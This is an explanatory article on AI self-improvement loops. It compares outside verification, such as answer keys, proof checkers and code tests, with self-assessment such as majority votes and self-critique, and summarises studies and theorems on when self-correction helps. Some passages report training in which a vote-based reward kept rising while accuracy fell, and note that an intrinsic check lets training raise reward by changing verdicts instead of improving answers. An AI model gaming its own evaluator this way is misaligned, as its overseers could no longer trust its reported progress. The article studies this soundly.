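# Self-improvement in AI systems: outside verification compared with self-assessment

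## What is a self-improvement loop, and who checks the result?

Self-improvement in artificial intelligence means that a system produces better versions of its own outputs, or of itself, without a person correcting each step. The idea predates any machine that could attempt it. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, traces it to I. J. Good's argument for an "intelligence explosion" and to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machines, hypothetical programs that rewrite themselves only after proving that the rewrite helps. Engineers now routinely use parts of the idea, mostly in large language models, which are programs that produce text piece by piece according to probabilities that depend on billions of adjustable numbers called weights.

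Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, require a self-improvement loop to run without continuing human annotation and to build each round on the results of earlier ones. The model doesn't have to improve unaided, since separate judges, checkers and teacher models may take part. A model that trains on proofs accepted by a proof checker therefore counts as self-improving, as does one that trains on whichever answer it gives most often.

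Both loops have the same three steps. The system generates several candidates, which may be answers, programs or changes to its own code. An evaluator, which is anything that gives a candidate a score or verdict, then rates each one. Finally, the system keeps the better candidates or trains on them. Only the ratings separate good candidates from bad ones, and Chen, Wang and Qu include this in their definition of self-improvement, where "better" means better according to some evaluator.

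### One problem through the loop

In an invented exercise, a bakery has 12 trays of 8 rolls and sells 3 trays. How many rolls are left? The correct answer is 72. A language model answers the question eight times, and each answer is a sample, meaning one complete output drawn at random according to the model's probabilities. Three samples give 72. The other five correctly compute the initial 96 rolls but subtract 3 instead of 24, giving 93.

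Suppose the evaluator is a short program with an answer key. It compares the final number in each sample with 72 and assigns a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The rest of the loop tries to increase this reward. The loop could stop there and return one of the matching samples, or it could go on to reinforcement learning, a family of training methods that adjust the weights so that outputs with higher reward become more probable. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) describes a common recipe for language models: sample a group of answers, score them, subtract the group's average reward from each score and divide by the group's standard deviation, then shift the weights in proportion to the result. Here the average is 0.375 and the standard deviation is about 0.48. Each correct sample gets +1.29 and each wrong one gets −0.77, so the update makes 72 more likely and 93 less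 likely.

If a majority vote replaces the answer key, the most frequent answer among the samples counts as correct. Here that is 93, the wrong answer, by five votes to three. The wrong samples get +0.77 and the right ones −1.29, so the same update rule, applied to the same samples, now trains the model towards its mistake.

Reinforcement learning in which a program checks each answer goes by the name of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. The term comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on a family of openly released models. The training material included 7,473 school arithmetic problems from a collection called GSM8K, and the checker worked as in the bakery example, except that a correct answer earned 10 points instead of 1. The quantity to maximise was, on average over samples,

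$$v(x,y) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\left[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\right],$$

where $v$ is the reward for output $y$ to question $x$, the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of moving. The version with 8 billion weights went from 84.3% to 87.6% on the GSM8K test; the version with 70 billion stayed at 93.5%. That was a modest start. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, name DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 and the Qwen3 series as models that reached their results in mathematics, coding and science by scaling the method up.

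Researchers describe the model in such a loop with two numbers. Pass@1 is the chance that a single sample is correct, and pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is. The standard estimate comes from Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*: draw $n$ samples, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute

$$\mathrm{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}},$$

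where the fraction is the share of k-sized draws that contain no correct sample. For the bakery problem pass@1 is 0.375, while pass@4 is 1 − 5/70, or about 0.93. A correct answer is nearly always somewhere among four samples. The distance between the two figures is the room an evaluator has to work in.

An evaluator's accuracy is described by its true-positive rate, the share of correct outputs it accepts, and its false-positive rate, the share of wrong outputs it accepts. On the eight bakery samples, the answer key has a true-positive rate of 1 and a false-positive rate of 0, and the majority vote has the reverse. Most real checkers fall between these extremes. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts from the fact that even programs written to check answers reject some correct ones and accept some wrong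 ones.

### Where the improvement is kept

The third step of the loop can store its gains in different places, and the word "self-improvement" covers all of them.

In the lightest version, the system revises its answer while its weights stay fixed. The model drafts an answer of 93, reviews the draft, accounts for the trays and changes the answer to 72. Self-Refine, a method from 2023, popularised this cycle of drafting, criticising and rewriting. The improvement lasts only for that conversation, so in a new one the model is as likely as before to answer 93.

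Training a model on selected outputs stores the improvement in its weights. STaR, an early example, has a model write out its reasoning for many problems, keeps the reasoning that ends in a correct answer, trains the model on it and repeats. The improvement carries over to new questions, and so does any error that the evaluator missed. Because STaR selects reasoning by its final answer, flawed reasoning that reaches the correct answer by luck also goes into the training set.

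A system can also change the harness, which is the program around the model: the prompts, the tools, the stored notes, and the code that decides when to stop. For the bakery problem, it might add a standing instruction to convert everything to the same unit before subtracting. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this on a larger scale, keeping an archive of modified versions of its own agent code and testing them on programming benchmarks. These changes accumulate, and people can read them, whereas nobody can usefully read a change to billions of weights. But Chen, Wang and Qu point out that a faulty procedure in a library that many agents share will spread to all of them.

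Sometimes the loop also changes the evaluator. In *Verifier-Harness Co-Evolution for Training-Free Self-Improvement on Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), the evaluator is a stored program made up of a list of criteria and a rule for combining them. After task 128 in a run of 500, the loop adopted a new version with two added criteria and a different combining rule, and used it from then on.

### Four kinds of evaluator

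Chen, Wang and Qu rank evaluators by how strong a guarantee a pass gives. They put formal verifiers at the top. These are programs that check every step of an argument against fixed logical rules. The usual example is the proof assistant Lean. A person or a model writes a proof as code, and Lean accepts it only if each step follows. An accepted proof proves the statement as written, which may not be the statement somebody had in mind. Formal verifiers apply only to formalised mathematics and to software whose required behaviour somebody has spelled out in logic.

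Execution and measured scores rank below them. The evaluator runs something and observes the result, such as whether a program passes its tests or how many milliseconds a new algorithm takes. Google's AlphaEvolve, which proposes programs and builds on those that score best, belongs in this category. In practice, so does an answer key, which compares a result with a stored one. A pass guarantees only what the evaluator measured. The coding benchmark that Chen, Tworek and colleagues introduced has an average of 7.7 tests per problem, and a function can pass all of them and still fail on another input. These checks apply much more widely than proofs, covering most programming, mathematics with a final answer, and any engineering problem with a number to maximize or minimize.

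Learned judges are models that score outputs. Some are trained on human preferences (reward models), and others are general models prompted to grade. They are popular because they can grade work such as essays, summaries and research plans, but their scores are only as reliable as the judge. Early tests found that model judges agreed with people about 80% of the time and tended to favour longer answers and their own writing.

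Intrinsic signals are at the bottom. These are scores that come only from the model's own outputs or probabilities. He and colleagues divide them into measures of certainty, such as the average probability the model gave to the words it chose, and measures of agreement among samples, such as the majority vote. They are easy to compute and need no answer key. Certainty can be measured for any text, but voting needs answers that a program can compare, so it works for the bakery example and poorly for an essay. Neither guarantees that an answer is true, because both rest on the assumption that what the model finds probable tends to be correct.

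A model's own confidence can be a much weaker check than unit tests. In an older experiment, Chen, Tworek and colleagues had a code-writing model produce 100 samples for each of 164 problems. A single sample solved 37.7% of the problems. Choosing the sample to which the model gave the highest average log-probability solved 44.5%, and choosing one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5%. This comparison favors the tests, because the same tests both selected and graded the samples, so 77.5% is the highest score any selection method could have reached. Choosing by the model's confidence achieved about a sixth of the possible gain over a single sample. In training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a 2025 model, He and colleagues found a related gap. Majority-vote rewards at first worked as well as answer-key rewards, but accuracy then fell while the vote-based reward kept rising.

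Chen, Wang and Qu make the larger claim that the strength of demonstrated self-improvement follows this order, with proofs and execution at the top and self-assessment last. They call it "a qualitative pattern we observe throughout the corpus, not a measured law". That caution is warranted, because one person classified the papers, nearly three quarters of them appeared in 2026, and the survey covers the work of large AI companies only where they publish it. The ranking also applies to signals rather than whole loops, so a loop with a highly ranked signal can still fail. In one case from the survey, a coding model's accuracy climbed and then collapsed under a reward that a program could verify.

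The pattern should also be treated with caution because demonstrating an improvement requires measuring it, which is easier on tasks with good checkers. Some of the apparent weakness of loops at the bottom of the order could therefore come from a lack of good evidence about them. The same difficulty affects a related claim by Jason Wei. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*, he proposes that the ease of training an AI system on a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. As support, he says that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and have since been solved. He also remarks that benchmarks that are hard to verify would struggle to become popular, which somewhat weakens this support.

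Wei's essay adds a point missing from the ranking, that preparation can change how easy something is to verify. Checking a solved sudoku is trivial. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them, and checking whether a diet works takes years longer than inventing it. But an answer key makes a competition problem quick to check, and good test cases do the same for code, because someone did the hard part in advance.

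### Outside or intrinsic

The ranking does not distinguish between a learned judge that is a separate model and one that is the model being trained. A check is outside if its verdict on a fixed output must stay the same when the weights of the model being improved change, and intrinsic if the verdict can change. A compiler is an outside check because it treats a given program the same way whatever happens to the model that wrote it. When the check is intrinsic, training can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by changing the verdict on the same answers.

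By this rule a majority vote is intrinsic because the votes come from the model, although the fixed counting procedure makes it look objective. After some training, the count for the bakery problem might be six to two for 72, and the same answer of 93 that was previously marked right would be marked wrong.

A model's verdict on its own answer is also intrinsic. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) reports that even small models judge their own solutions much more accurately after being trained to do so, which means the verdict depends on the model's weights. However, He and colleagues class self-verification as an external reward, because checking is far easier than solving on some tasks, such as Countdown, a puzzle in which one combines given numbers to reach a target. Easier checking may well make the verdicts more accurate, but they still come from the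 model.

A frozen copy of the starting model, used as a judge, technically meets the rule because later training cannot change it. But it starts with every blind spot of the model it judges. If the original confuses trays with rolls, the copy probably will too. An outside check is therefore independent of that training, but it can still be poor.

Grading by a model that has a reference solution is harder to classify. The reference comes from outside, but the comparison depends on the grader's weights, so the check doesn't count as outside verification if the grader is the model being trained. How much this matters depends on what is being compared. If the reference and the answer are both 72, hardly any change in the weights would alter the verdict. Comparing two page-long proofs that take different approaches still requires a good deal of judgement. The check counts as outside verification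 if a program, or a separate model whose weights stay fixed, does the comparison.

Human answer keys are an outside check, even though people make mistakes in them, because training the model cannot change the key. If the key for the bakery problem wrongly listed 93, every correct sample would earn no reward, however good the model became.

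## Can a model fix its own answer without outside help?

Revision with fixed weights is the easiest self-improvement loop to test, because it requires no training and an experimenter only has to compare the answers before and after. People hope it will work because checking an answer seems easier than producing one. *Mind the Gap* (2024) starts from this intuition. If a model could reliably correct 93 to 72 in the bakery problem by rereading its own work, many tasks would need no answer key.

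By 2023 several teams had reported gains of this kind. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) reran the tests without any outside feedback, a setting they call intrinsic self-correction, and the gains disappeared. They used three separate prompts to have the model answer the question, review its answer for problems, and answer again in light of the review. A second round repeated the last two steps, so two rounds took five calls to the model instead of one.

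GPT-4 solved 95.5% of a sample of 200 GSM8K problems at the first attempt, 91.5% after one round of self-correction and 89.0% after two, a net loss of 13 problems. On CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round and recovered only to 41.8% after the second. Its GSM8K score barely changed (75.9% to 74.7%), mostly because it kept its original answer about three quarters of the time. Its changes more often made a correct answer wrong than a wrong answer correct.

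Some of the harm probably came from the wording of the review prompt. Telling a model to find problems suggests that there are some, and the wrong options in CommonSenseQA often look plausible. Huang and colleagues therefore tried three review prompts on the newer GPT-4-Turbo, including one that said the answer might be correct. None raised its score on either test. But with the best prompt, the model's GSM8K score fell by only one problem out of 200, so for that model the evidence that review doesn't help is stronger than the evidence that it hurts.

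A little algebra explains why good models have so much to lose. Suppose a model answers a share $a$ of questions correctly, and revision spoils a share $d$ of its correct answers and repairs a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Its accuracy afterwards is

$$a' = a(1-d) + (1-a)r,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if $r/d > a/(1-a)$. At 50% accuracy, revision helps as long as it repairs at a higher rate than it spoils. At GPT-4's 95.5%, the repair rate has to be more than 21 times the spoiling rate.

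### Where the earlier gains came from

Huang and colleagues traced the earlier successes to three features of the experiments. The most important was hidden use of the answer key. Two well-known methods, Reflexion and RCI, stopped revising as soon as the answer matched the correct label. In the formula, this sets $d$ to zero, because the loop never revises a correct answer, while each wrong one gets another try. With this rule, GPT-4 rose to 97.5% on GSM8K, and GPT-3.5 rose to 89.7% on CommonSenseQA, where it had collapsed without the label. Such results are especially easy to get on multiple-choice questions. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) point out in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models on Reasoning and Planning* that an agent can solve any question with n options after n − 1 rejections just by not repeating an answer.

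Another problem was unequal numbers of samples. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read and criticise one another's answers, but the published comparison set debate against a majority vote among fewer responses. Huang and colleagues ran three copies of GPT-3.5 for two rounds on the whole GSM8K test and counted every response. Debate was more accurate than a single answer but less accurate than a majority vote among the same number of responses. A single answer scored 76.7%. With six responses, debate scored 83.2% and the majority vote 85.3%. With nine, debate scored 83.0% and the vote 88.2%.

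The remaining problem was a weak first prompt. One task in the Self-Refine experiments was to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given concepts, but the original prompt didn't clearly say that every concept had to appear. The feedback prompt did, and coverage rose from 44% to 67%. Huang and colleagues put the requirement into the first prompt instead. Coverage was then 81.8% on the first attempt, and the Self-Refine revision step reduced it to 75.1%.

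A fair test of any later claim that a model has corrected itself is run without using the correct answers to guide the correction. The competing method gets as many samples as self-correction does, and the model receives all the information about the task at the start.

### Finding an error and repairing it

Revision might fail because the model can't find the error, or because it can't correct an error it has found. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) tested these two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written to simple exercises, such as sorting words alphabetically or keeping track of shuffled objects. Human annotators marked the first wrong step in each solution, except for one exercise, where a program did so. The annotators had no special expertise and agreed almost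 perfectly.

The models did much worse at the same job. GPT-4, the best of the five, identified the mistaken step, or correctly reported that there was none, in 52.9% of cases. PaLM 2, checking solutions it had written itself, was right in at most 24.7% of cases across the five tasks.

For the repair test, PaLM 2 received the location of the first error. It kept everything before that step, regenerated the step up to eight times until it came out differently, and continued from there. On the shuffled objects task, this corrected 43.9% of the wrong answers and made 6.7% of the right ones wrong. Regenerating from a randomly chosen step corrected only 20.4% of the wrong answers, so knowing where the error was helped more than retrying alone.

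"Repair" is a generous word for this, because the model didn't have to explain or even understand the error. It only sampled again from the point where someone else had found one. Even when the location is known, revision can make a strong model less accurate. Tyen and colleagues calculate that, at those rates, a model that starts at 50% accuracy would rise to 68.6%, but one that starts at 99% would fall to 92.8%. The break-even point is roughly 87%, but this estimate is uncertain because the rate at which revision spoils correct answers comes from only 45 answers, three of which became wrong. When they simulated less reliable error-finding, the repairs outweighed the losses on most tasks once the location was right 60 to 70% of the time. PaLM 2's own accuracy at finding errors was far lower.

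Recent models are much better at checking answers, but there are still signs that they have trouble checking their own. *Hard2Verify* (2025) tested models on judging individual steps in solutions to very difficult mathematics problems. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions, against 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in other models' solutions. GPT-5 also caught the smallest share in Gemini's solutions, so at least part of Gemini's difficulty came from the errors being hard for either model to spot, rather than from a bias towards its own work.

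### Choosing among one's own answers

A model that is bad at revising its answers might still be able to pick the best of several. Selection tests judgement more cleanly than revision does, because the model can't spoil a good answer by rewriting it. In *The Self-Verification Cliff*, Jain drew eight samples from recent models for each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition with whole-number answers. At least one of GPT-5.4-mini's samples was correct on 54.7% of the problems. When the model had to pick one of the eight using its own judgement, it picked a correct one on 41.9%. It therefore picked a wrong answer on 11 problems for which it had also produced a correct one.

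Jain calls this a structural ceiling on what a model can do for itself. According to the abstract, self-selection recovered 36% of the available headroom. If headroom means the gap in accuracy between one random sample and the best of eight, a random sample was right about 35% of the time and the model's judgement added about seven percentage points. Gemini-3.5-flash recovered 43% of the headroom.

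Compared with self-selection, letting a stronger model from a different family choose the answer raised the result by 3.5 points, while letting a weaker one choose lowered it by 2.3 points. These differences amount to only three and two problems out of 86, though it is plausible that another model helps only if it is good enough. Jain's claim that the gap widens as models get better at generating answers is based on only two model families. The 11 missed problems are stronger evidence than either of these findings.

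### Ten rounds of self-critique

A model might eventually notice its mistake if it continued past one or two rounds. In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) ran ten rounds of self-critique on three small models: GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The 144 sequences covered arithmetic, code, explanation and reflection. Half had no outside input, and the other half received one outside check at round three, such as a calculation or a fact.

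DeVilling measured change by normalised edit distance, which is 0 when two successive versions are identical and rises as more of the text differs. Without outside input, the distance fell by 55%, from 0.193 in the first two rounds to 0.087 in rounds six and seven. It fell by 84% for the Claude model and 37% for the Gemini model. In the sequences with a check, the distance rose by 28%, from 0.148 before the check to 0.190 just after it. DeVilling concludes that self-critique without outside evidence settles into repetition, and that even one check makes the text start changing more again.

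But the amount a text changes is a poor measure of progress. A model that has correctly reached 72 rolls should stop changing its answer, and its edit distance would then fall to zero. A model with the wrong answer could rewrite every sentence of its explanation and still finish with 93, while correcting 93 to 72 might alter only two characters. The rebound after the check is a poor measure for a similar reason, since any new material in a prompt is likely to change the next output, whether or not the output gets better.

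DeVilling anticipates part of this objection by reporting accuracy for arithmetic and code. Without a check, accuracy stayed level or fell slightly over the rounds, so the models weren't settling on correct answers. This is the more useful finding, and it agrees with Huang and colleagues. DeVilling gives no matching accuracy figure for the sequences that received a check, so it is unclear whether the renewed movement made the answers more accurate.

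The accompanying theory also goes too far if it means that rereading can never help without new evidence. Someone who adds up a column of figures a second time can find mistakes without any new evidence. DeVilling allows for this by exempting procedures in which every step applies a verifiable operation, as in a theorem prover. The exemption covers a language model only if the model can carry out such a procedure on its own output, and the best evidence on that comes from planning tasks.

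### The dispute over planning

Blocksworld is a standard planning exercise in which blocks must be moved one at a time from one arrangement to another. Each move has preconditions, for example that nothing lies on top of the block. A program can check a plan without error by following the moves in order, so experimenters can compare the model's judgment of a plan with the correct result.

Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023), in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, had GPT-4 write plans, judge them and try again until it approved one or had made 15 attempts. They write in the abstract that self-critique "appears to diminish" performance, but their results table shows a rise from 40 problems solved out of 100 with a single attempt to 55 with self-critique. Self-critique did worse than a sound outside checker, with which GPT-4 solved 88. They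 also report that GPT-4 approved 38 of the 45 final plans that were wrong. That figure overstates how often GPT-4 approves wrong plans, because the loop ends when it approves a plan, so wrongly approved plans are overrepresented among the final ones. In the later study by Stechly and colleagues, GPT-4 accepted 64 of 345 wrong Blocksworld plans, or about 19%.

The later study covered three more tasks: combining four numbers to make 24 (the Game of 24), colouring the points of a graph so that connected points have different colours, and solving a version of Blocksworld with disguised names. GPT-4 attempted 100 problems of each kind.

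| Task | One attempt | Self-critique, up to 15 rounds | Most common of 15 answers | Up to 15 attempts, outside checker decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 6% | 28% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 14% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 42% | 68% |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 4% | 9% |

In graph colouring, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings, so the loop discarded good answers and went on to worse ones. In the last column, the model received no criticism and answered the same question repeatedly until the outside checker accepted an answer. Explaining the first error to the model raised Blocksworld accuracy further, to 87%, but on the other tasks, repeated guessing with the outside checker did about as well as detailed feedback.

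Even then, the exception was Blocksworld, where self-critique beat both a single attempt and voting. But voting is a weak baseline here, because a problem can have many valid plans, which can split the vote among correct answers.

Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, obtained much larger gains on the same kind of problem. Their critique prompt gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the rules and told it to go through the plan one action at a time, checking whether each action's preconditions held and then writing down the resulting state. If the model judged the plan wrong, the plan and the critique went into the next prompt, for up to ten rounds. On Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks, accuracy rose from 49.8% to 85.5%, and to 89.3% when the verdict was the majority of five critiques. The same loop with an outside checker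 reached 91.5%. On a set of delivery-planning problems, accuracy rose from 60.7% to 93.2%, compared with 95.0% with the outside checker.

The improvement depended on the critique procedure. In a separate test on 1,000 larger Blocksworld problems, first attempts scored about 56%, and the full critique prompt, without examples or voting, raised this to 79.5%. Without the rules, the final score was 74.4%. Removing the numbered procedure as well lowered it to 64.0%. A general request to verify the plan by reasoning about it produced 57.5%, hardly better than no critique. This positive result is therefore compatible with negative results from free-form criticism.

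All three flaws that Huang and colleagues identified are present to some degree in this result. In the best Blocksworld runs, the team used an outside checker to make sure that the eight example critiques in the prompt had correct verdicts. This can't explain much of the gain, since a prompt with no examples did about as well (79.5% against 79.7%), and the delivery problems used no examples either. The difference in the number of samples is more serious. The plain loop made about six calls per problem and the version with five votes made about 14, while the baseline made one. Extra attempts alone are unlikely to account for a gain of 36 points, given how little GPT-4 gained from voting among 15 plans, but only a baseline with as many calls could have settled the question. The prompts also differed, because the critic had to work through every state, while the planner was not asked to reason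 step by step, which Bohnet and colleagues leave as a possible extension. Some of the gain may come simply from working through the states, and a planner that did so from the start might have had less to correct.

The gains also depended on the model and the problem. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 68.0% to 89.5%, while Gemma 2, a smaller open model, did not improve on Blocksworld. Gemini's rise from 39.7% to 43.5% on a harder set of navigation problems was within the margin of error. These models are all from 2024. The result still refutes the general claim that a model can't improve its answers without outside feedback.

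### What revision is good for now

Planning is a favourable case because the rules are explicit and each check is small. In their 2026 survey, Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study that concludes more generally that unaided correction keeps some value for explicit, checkable constraints but has less for open-ended reasoning. Even with an explicit constraint, revision can make an answer worse. The instruction "Use all of these concepts" is explicit, yet when GPT-3.5's first prompt was clear, its revised answers covered fewer of the concepts.

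Revision also helps with style. The survey describes a comparison of nine models translating literature in seven language pairs. Revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, while its effect on faithfulness to the original was smaller and less consistent. A reader who judged the revised translations by how well they read could easily overestimate how much revision had corrected.

All these methods still require a lot of computation. Another study in the survey compared 34 configurations of majority voting, self-refinement, debate and mixtures of models. The largest gain over a single chain of reasoning was 7.1 points, and it took about 20 times the computation. Voting stopped improving early, while methods with several agents continued to gain. That qualifies the older result on debate, which covered only nine responses from one model, but improving the first attempt may often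 be a better use of the extra computation.

Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, do much of this revision within a single response. More revision is not necessarily a good sign, since according to the survey, incorrect solutions contain more unproductive self-reflection than correct ones of the same length. One response is to train models to revise instead of relying on a prompt. A method called ThinkTwice alternates between training a model to solve problems and training it to refine its solutions, with the same right-or-wrong reward for both. After training, the model can revise without an answer key because the outside signal has already shaped its weights.

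## Why can self-checking help at all, and where does the gain stop?

Gemini repaired Blocksworld plans using only its own critiques, yet a theorem of information theory seems to forbid such gains. Let $T$ be the correct answers to a set of questions, $W$ a model's weights, and $W'$ its weights after training on its own outputs and verdicts. The data-processing inequality then gives

$$I(T;W') \le I(T;W),$$

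where $I$ measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The outputs and verdicts depend only on $W$, the questions and random sampling. Unless the questions give away their answers, training on this material can't add anything about $T$ that $W$ lacked. An answer key avoids the problem by bringing $T$ in from outside.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, suggest that self-checking can help because a model may contain knowledge that is hard to extract by ordinary sampling. (This is not the team that tested self-correction.) Their main example is the model's most likely complete response. Computing the probability of a given response is easy, because it only requires multiplying the probabilities of its successive words. Finding the most likely response requires searching an enormous set, and in the worst case no known method does this efficiently.

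Greedy decoding, which takes the most probable next word at each step, can miss the most probable full response. Suppose a model starts with "First" with probability 0.6 and then has ten equally likely continuations, but starts with "Each" with probability 0.4 and then has only one. Greedy decoding picks "First" and ends with a response of probability 0.06, although the response starting with "Each" has probability 0.4.

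Sharpening means moving probability onto the responses that the model itself scores highest. The score can be a confidence measure, a majority vote or the model's rating when prompted to judge the response. If good responses tend to score well, sharpening improves the model without adding information.

### What the sharpening theorems prove

The theorems use the simplest score, the log-probability of the whole response. Write $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ for the original model and $y^\star(x)$ for its likeliest response to question $x$. A new model $\hat\pi$ is $(\epsilon,\delta)$-sharpened if

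$$\Pr_x\left[\hat\pi(y^\star(x)\mid x)\ge 1-\delta\right]\ge 1-\epsilon.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the new model must give the old model's most likely response at least 90% of the time on at least 95% of questions. Greedy decoding is certain to find any response with a probability above one half, so moderate sharpening is enough.

Sampling can find the likeliest response only if it turns up in a reasonable number of samples. Huang and colleagues express this condition, called coverage, as

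$$C_{\mathrm{cov}}=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y^\star(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

which is the average number of samples needed to see the likeliest response once. If that response has probability 0.02 on every question, the coefficient is 50. For long responses it can be astronomically large.

The basic algorithm draws several samples per question, keeps the one with the highest probability and trains the model on it. Huang and colleagues prove that this produces a sharpened model with a total number of samples of order

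$$\frac{C_{\mathrm{cov}}\,\log(|\Pi|/\rho)\,\log(1/\delta)}{\delta\,\epsilon^2},$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of models that training could produce and $\rho$ is the permitted chance of failure. The proof assumes that one of those models can reproduce the selected responses. A second theorem shows that, in the worst case, any method that only draws samples and reads off their probabilities needs a number of samples that grows with $C_{\mathrm{cov}}$.

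Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unfamiliar responses can do without coverage if the set of possible models has a suitable structure and the most likely response beats the runner-up by a fixed margin. Huang and colleagues' worked example is a simple linear model, which they call stylised.

None of these theorems shows whether the likeliest response is correct, so that has to be tested by experiment. If the likeliest response to the bakery problem is the short calculation that subtracts 3 from 96, a perfectly sharpened model will answer 93 almost every time.

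Huang and colleagues tested this method on seven models from 2024 or earlier, drawing 50 responses per question and choosing the most probable one. This beat a single random sample for every combination of model and test. It did not always beat greedy decoding, and in some cases accuracy fell as the number of samples grew. One reason was that some models were too weak for their probabilities to be a good guide. Another was that short responses tend to have higher probabilities, so the method sometimes chose answers that left out useful reasoning.

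Training on the selected responses also helped. The accuracy of Phi-3.5-Mini, a small Microsoft model, rose by 19% relative to greedy decoding on MATH, a set of competition problems, but by only 2% on GSM8K. These figures probably overstate the gain, because the team trained only on combinations that already looked promising and reported the best checkpoint from each run.

### How much a model's verdicts are worth

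*Mind the Gap* provides a more direct measure that works for any kind of verdict. For a generator $f$ and a verifier $g$, the generation-verification gap is

$$\mathrm{gap}(f,g)=J\left(f[w(\hat u_g)]\right)-J(f).$$

Here $J$ is average accuracy, $\hat u_g$ is the verifier's score for an answer, $w$ turns that score into a weight, and $f[w(\hat u_g)]$ is the generator's answers after reweighting. With a yes-or-no check, accepted answers get weight 1 and rejected ones get 0, so the gap is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. In self-improvement, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

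Suppose a model answers a question 100 times and is right 40 times. Its self-check passes 80% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 32 right answers and 18 wrong ones. The kept set is 64% correct, and the gap is 24 percentage points. In general, if a share $a$ of the answers is correct and the check passes a share $p$ of the right ones and $q$ of the wrong ones, the accuracy $a'$ of the kept set satisfies

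$$\frac{a'}{1-a'}=\frac{p}{q}\cdot\frac{a}{1-a}.$$

Only the ratio $p/q$ matters for accuracy. A check that passes 80% of both right and wrong answers doesn't improve accuracy, and neither does one that passes 10% of both. A strict check that rejects many right answers can still improve accuracy a great deal, although it uses more samples.

A model that is already 99% accurate can gain at most one percentage point, so *Mind the Gap* also defines a relative gap. This measure divides the gain on each question by the difference between a perfect score and the original accuracy, then averages over questions. In the example, the relative gap is 24/60, or 40%.

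The experiments used Qwen, Llama and Yi models from 2023 and 2024 that had not been trained to follow instructions. Each model wrote 128 answers per question and judged each one once. In one method, the score was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In others, the model reasoned about the answer before giving a verdict or a mark out of ten. In another, it compared answers in pairs in a knockout tournament.

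The smallest models gained nothing from nearly all of these methods, even on problems they could sometimes solve. With some methods, especially scoring answers out of ten, the relative gap grew steadily with the amount of computation used in the model's original training. The team conjectures that it grows linearly with the logarithm of that computation. The absolute gap showed no such trend. The word-probability method was often unreliable even for medium-sized models.

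The gain depended heavily on the quality of the judge. With the word-probability method, Qwen-2 72B improved the 0.5B model's answers on GSM8K by 24.9 points but its own by only 2.4. The 0.5B model made the 72B model's answers 4.1 points worse. A stronger model's mistakes are harder to spot, even for the model itself.

A check that is easy in theory may still be too hard for a particular model. On 4×4 sudokus, the three smaller Qwen-2 models gained almost nothing, while the 72B model rose from 8.8% to 25.8%. The team suspects that the smaller models' training data included plenty of checked mathematics but little checked sudoku.

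### Facts the model can recognise but not recall

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point from judging its own answers, even though their initial accuracy of 6.5% to 41.5% left plenty of room to improve. *Mind the Gap* suggests this is because a model either learned a fact or didn't, and checking adds little either way.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found an intermediate stage in which models can tell whether a proposed answer is correct but cannot yet produce it themselves. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a fictitious disease, and tested them throughout training. With enough training, most of the models closed this gap. During later training on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to produce the answers faster than the ability to recognise them.

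The same pattern appears in larger models on facts they have probably seen only a few times. GPT-5.4 was right 50% of the time when asked for the scores of basketball games from around 2013. When shown scores to check, it accepted 80% of the correct ones and rejected 88% of the wrong ones. If it judged its own answers equally well, 87% of the answers it kept would be correct, by the formula above.

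That estimate is optimistic because the experimenters supplied the wrong scores, and a model probably finds its own mistakes more convincing than somebody else's. Davidson and colleagues didn't test whether filtering improves the model's own answers, so the result on Natural Questions is still the more direct evidence about self-improvement.

### Why repeated rounds level off

If training copies the kept set exactly, the model in the filtering example starts the second round with 64% accuracy. If the check stays as good as before, the second kept set will be 83% correct, the third 93%, and later ones will approach 100%. But if the check now passes 60% of the wrong answers, the second kept set will be only 70% correct.

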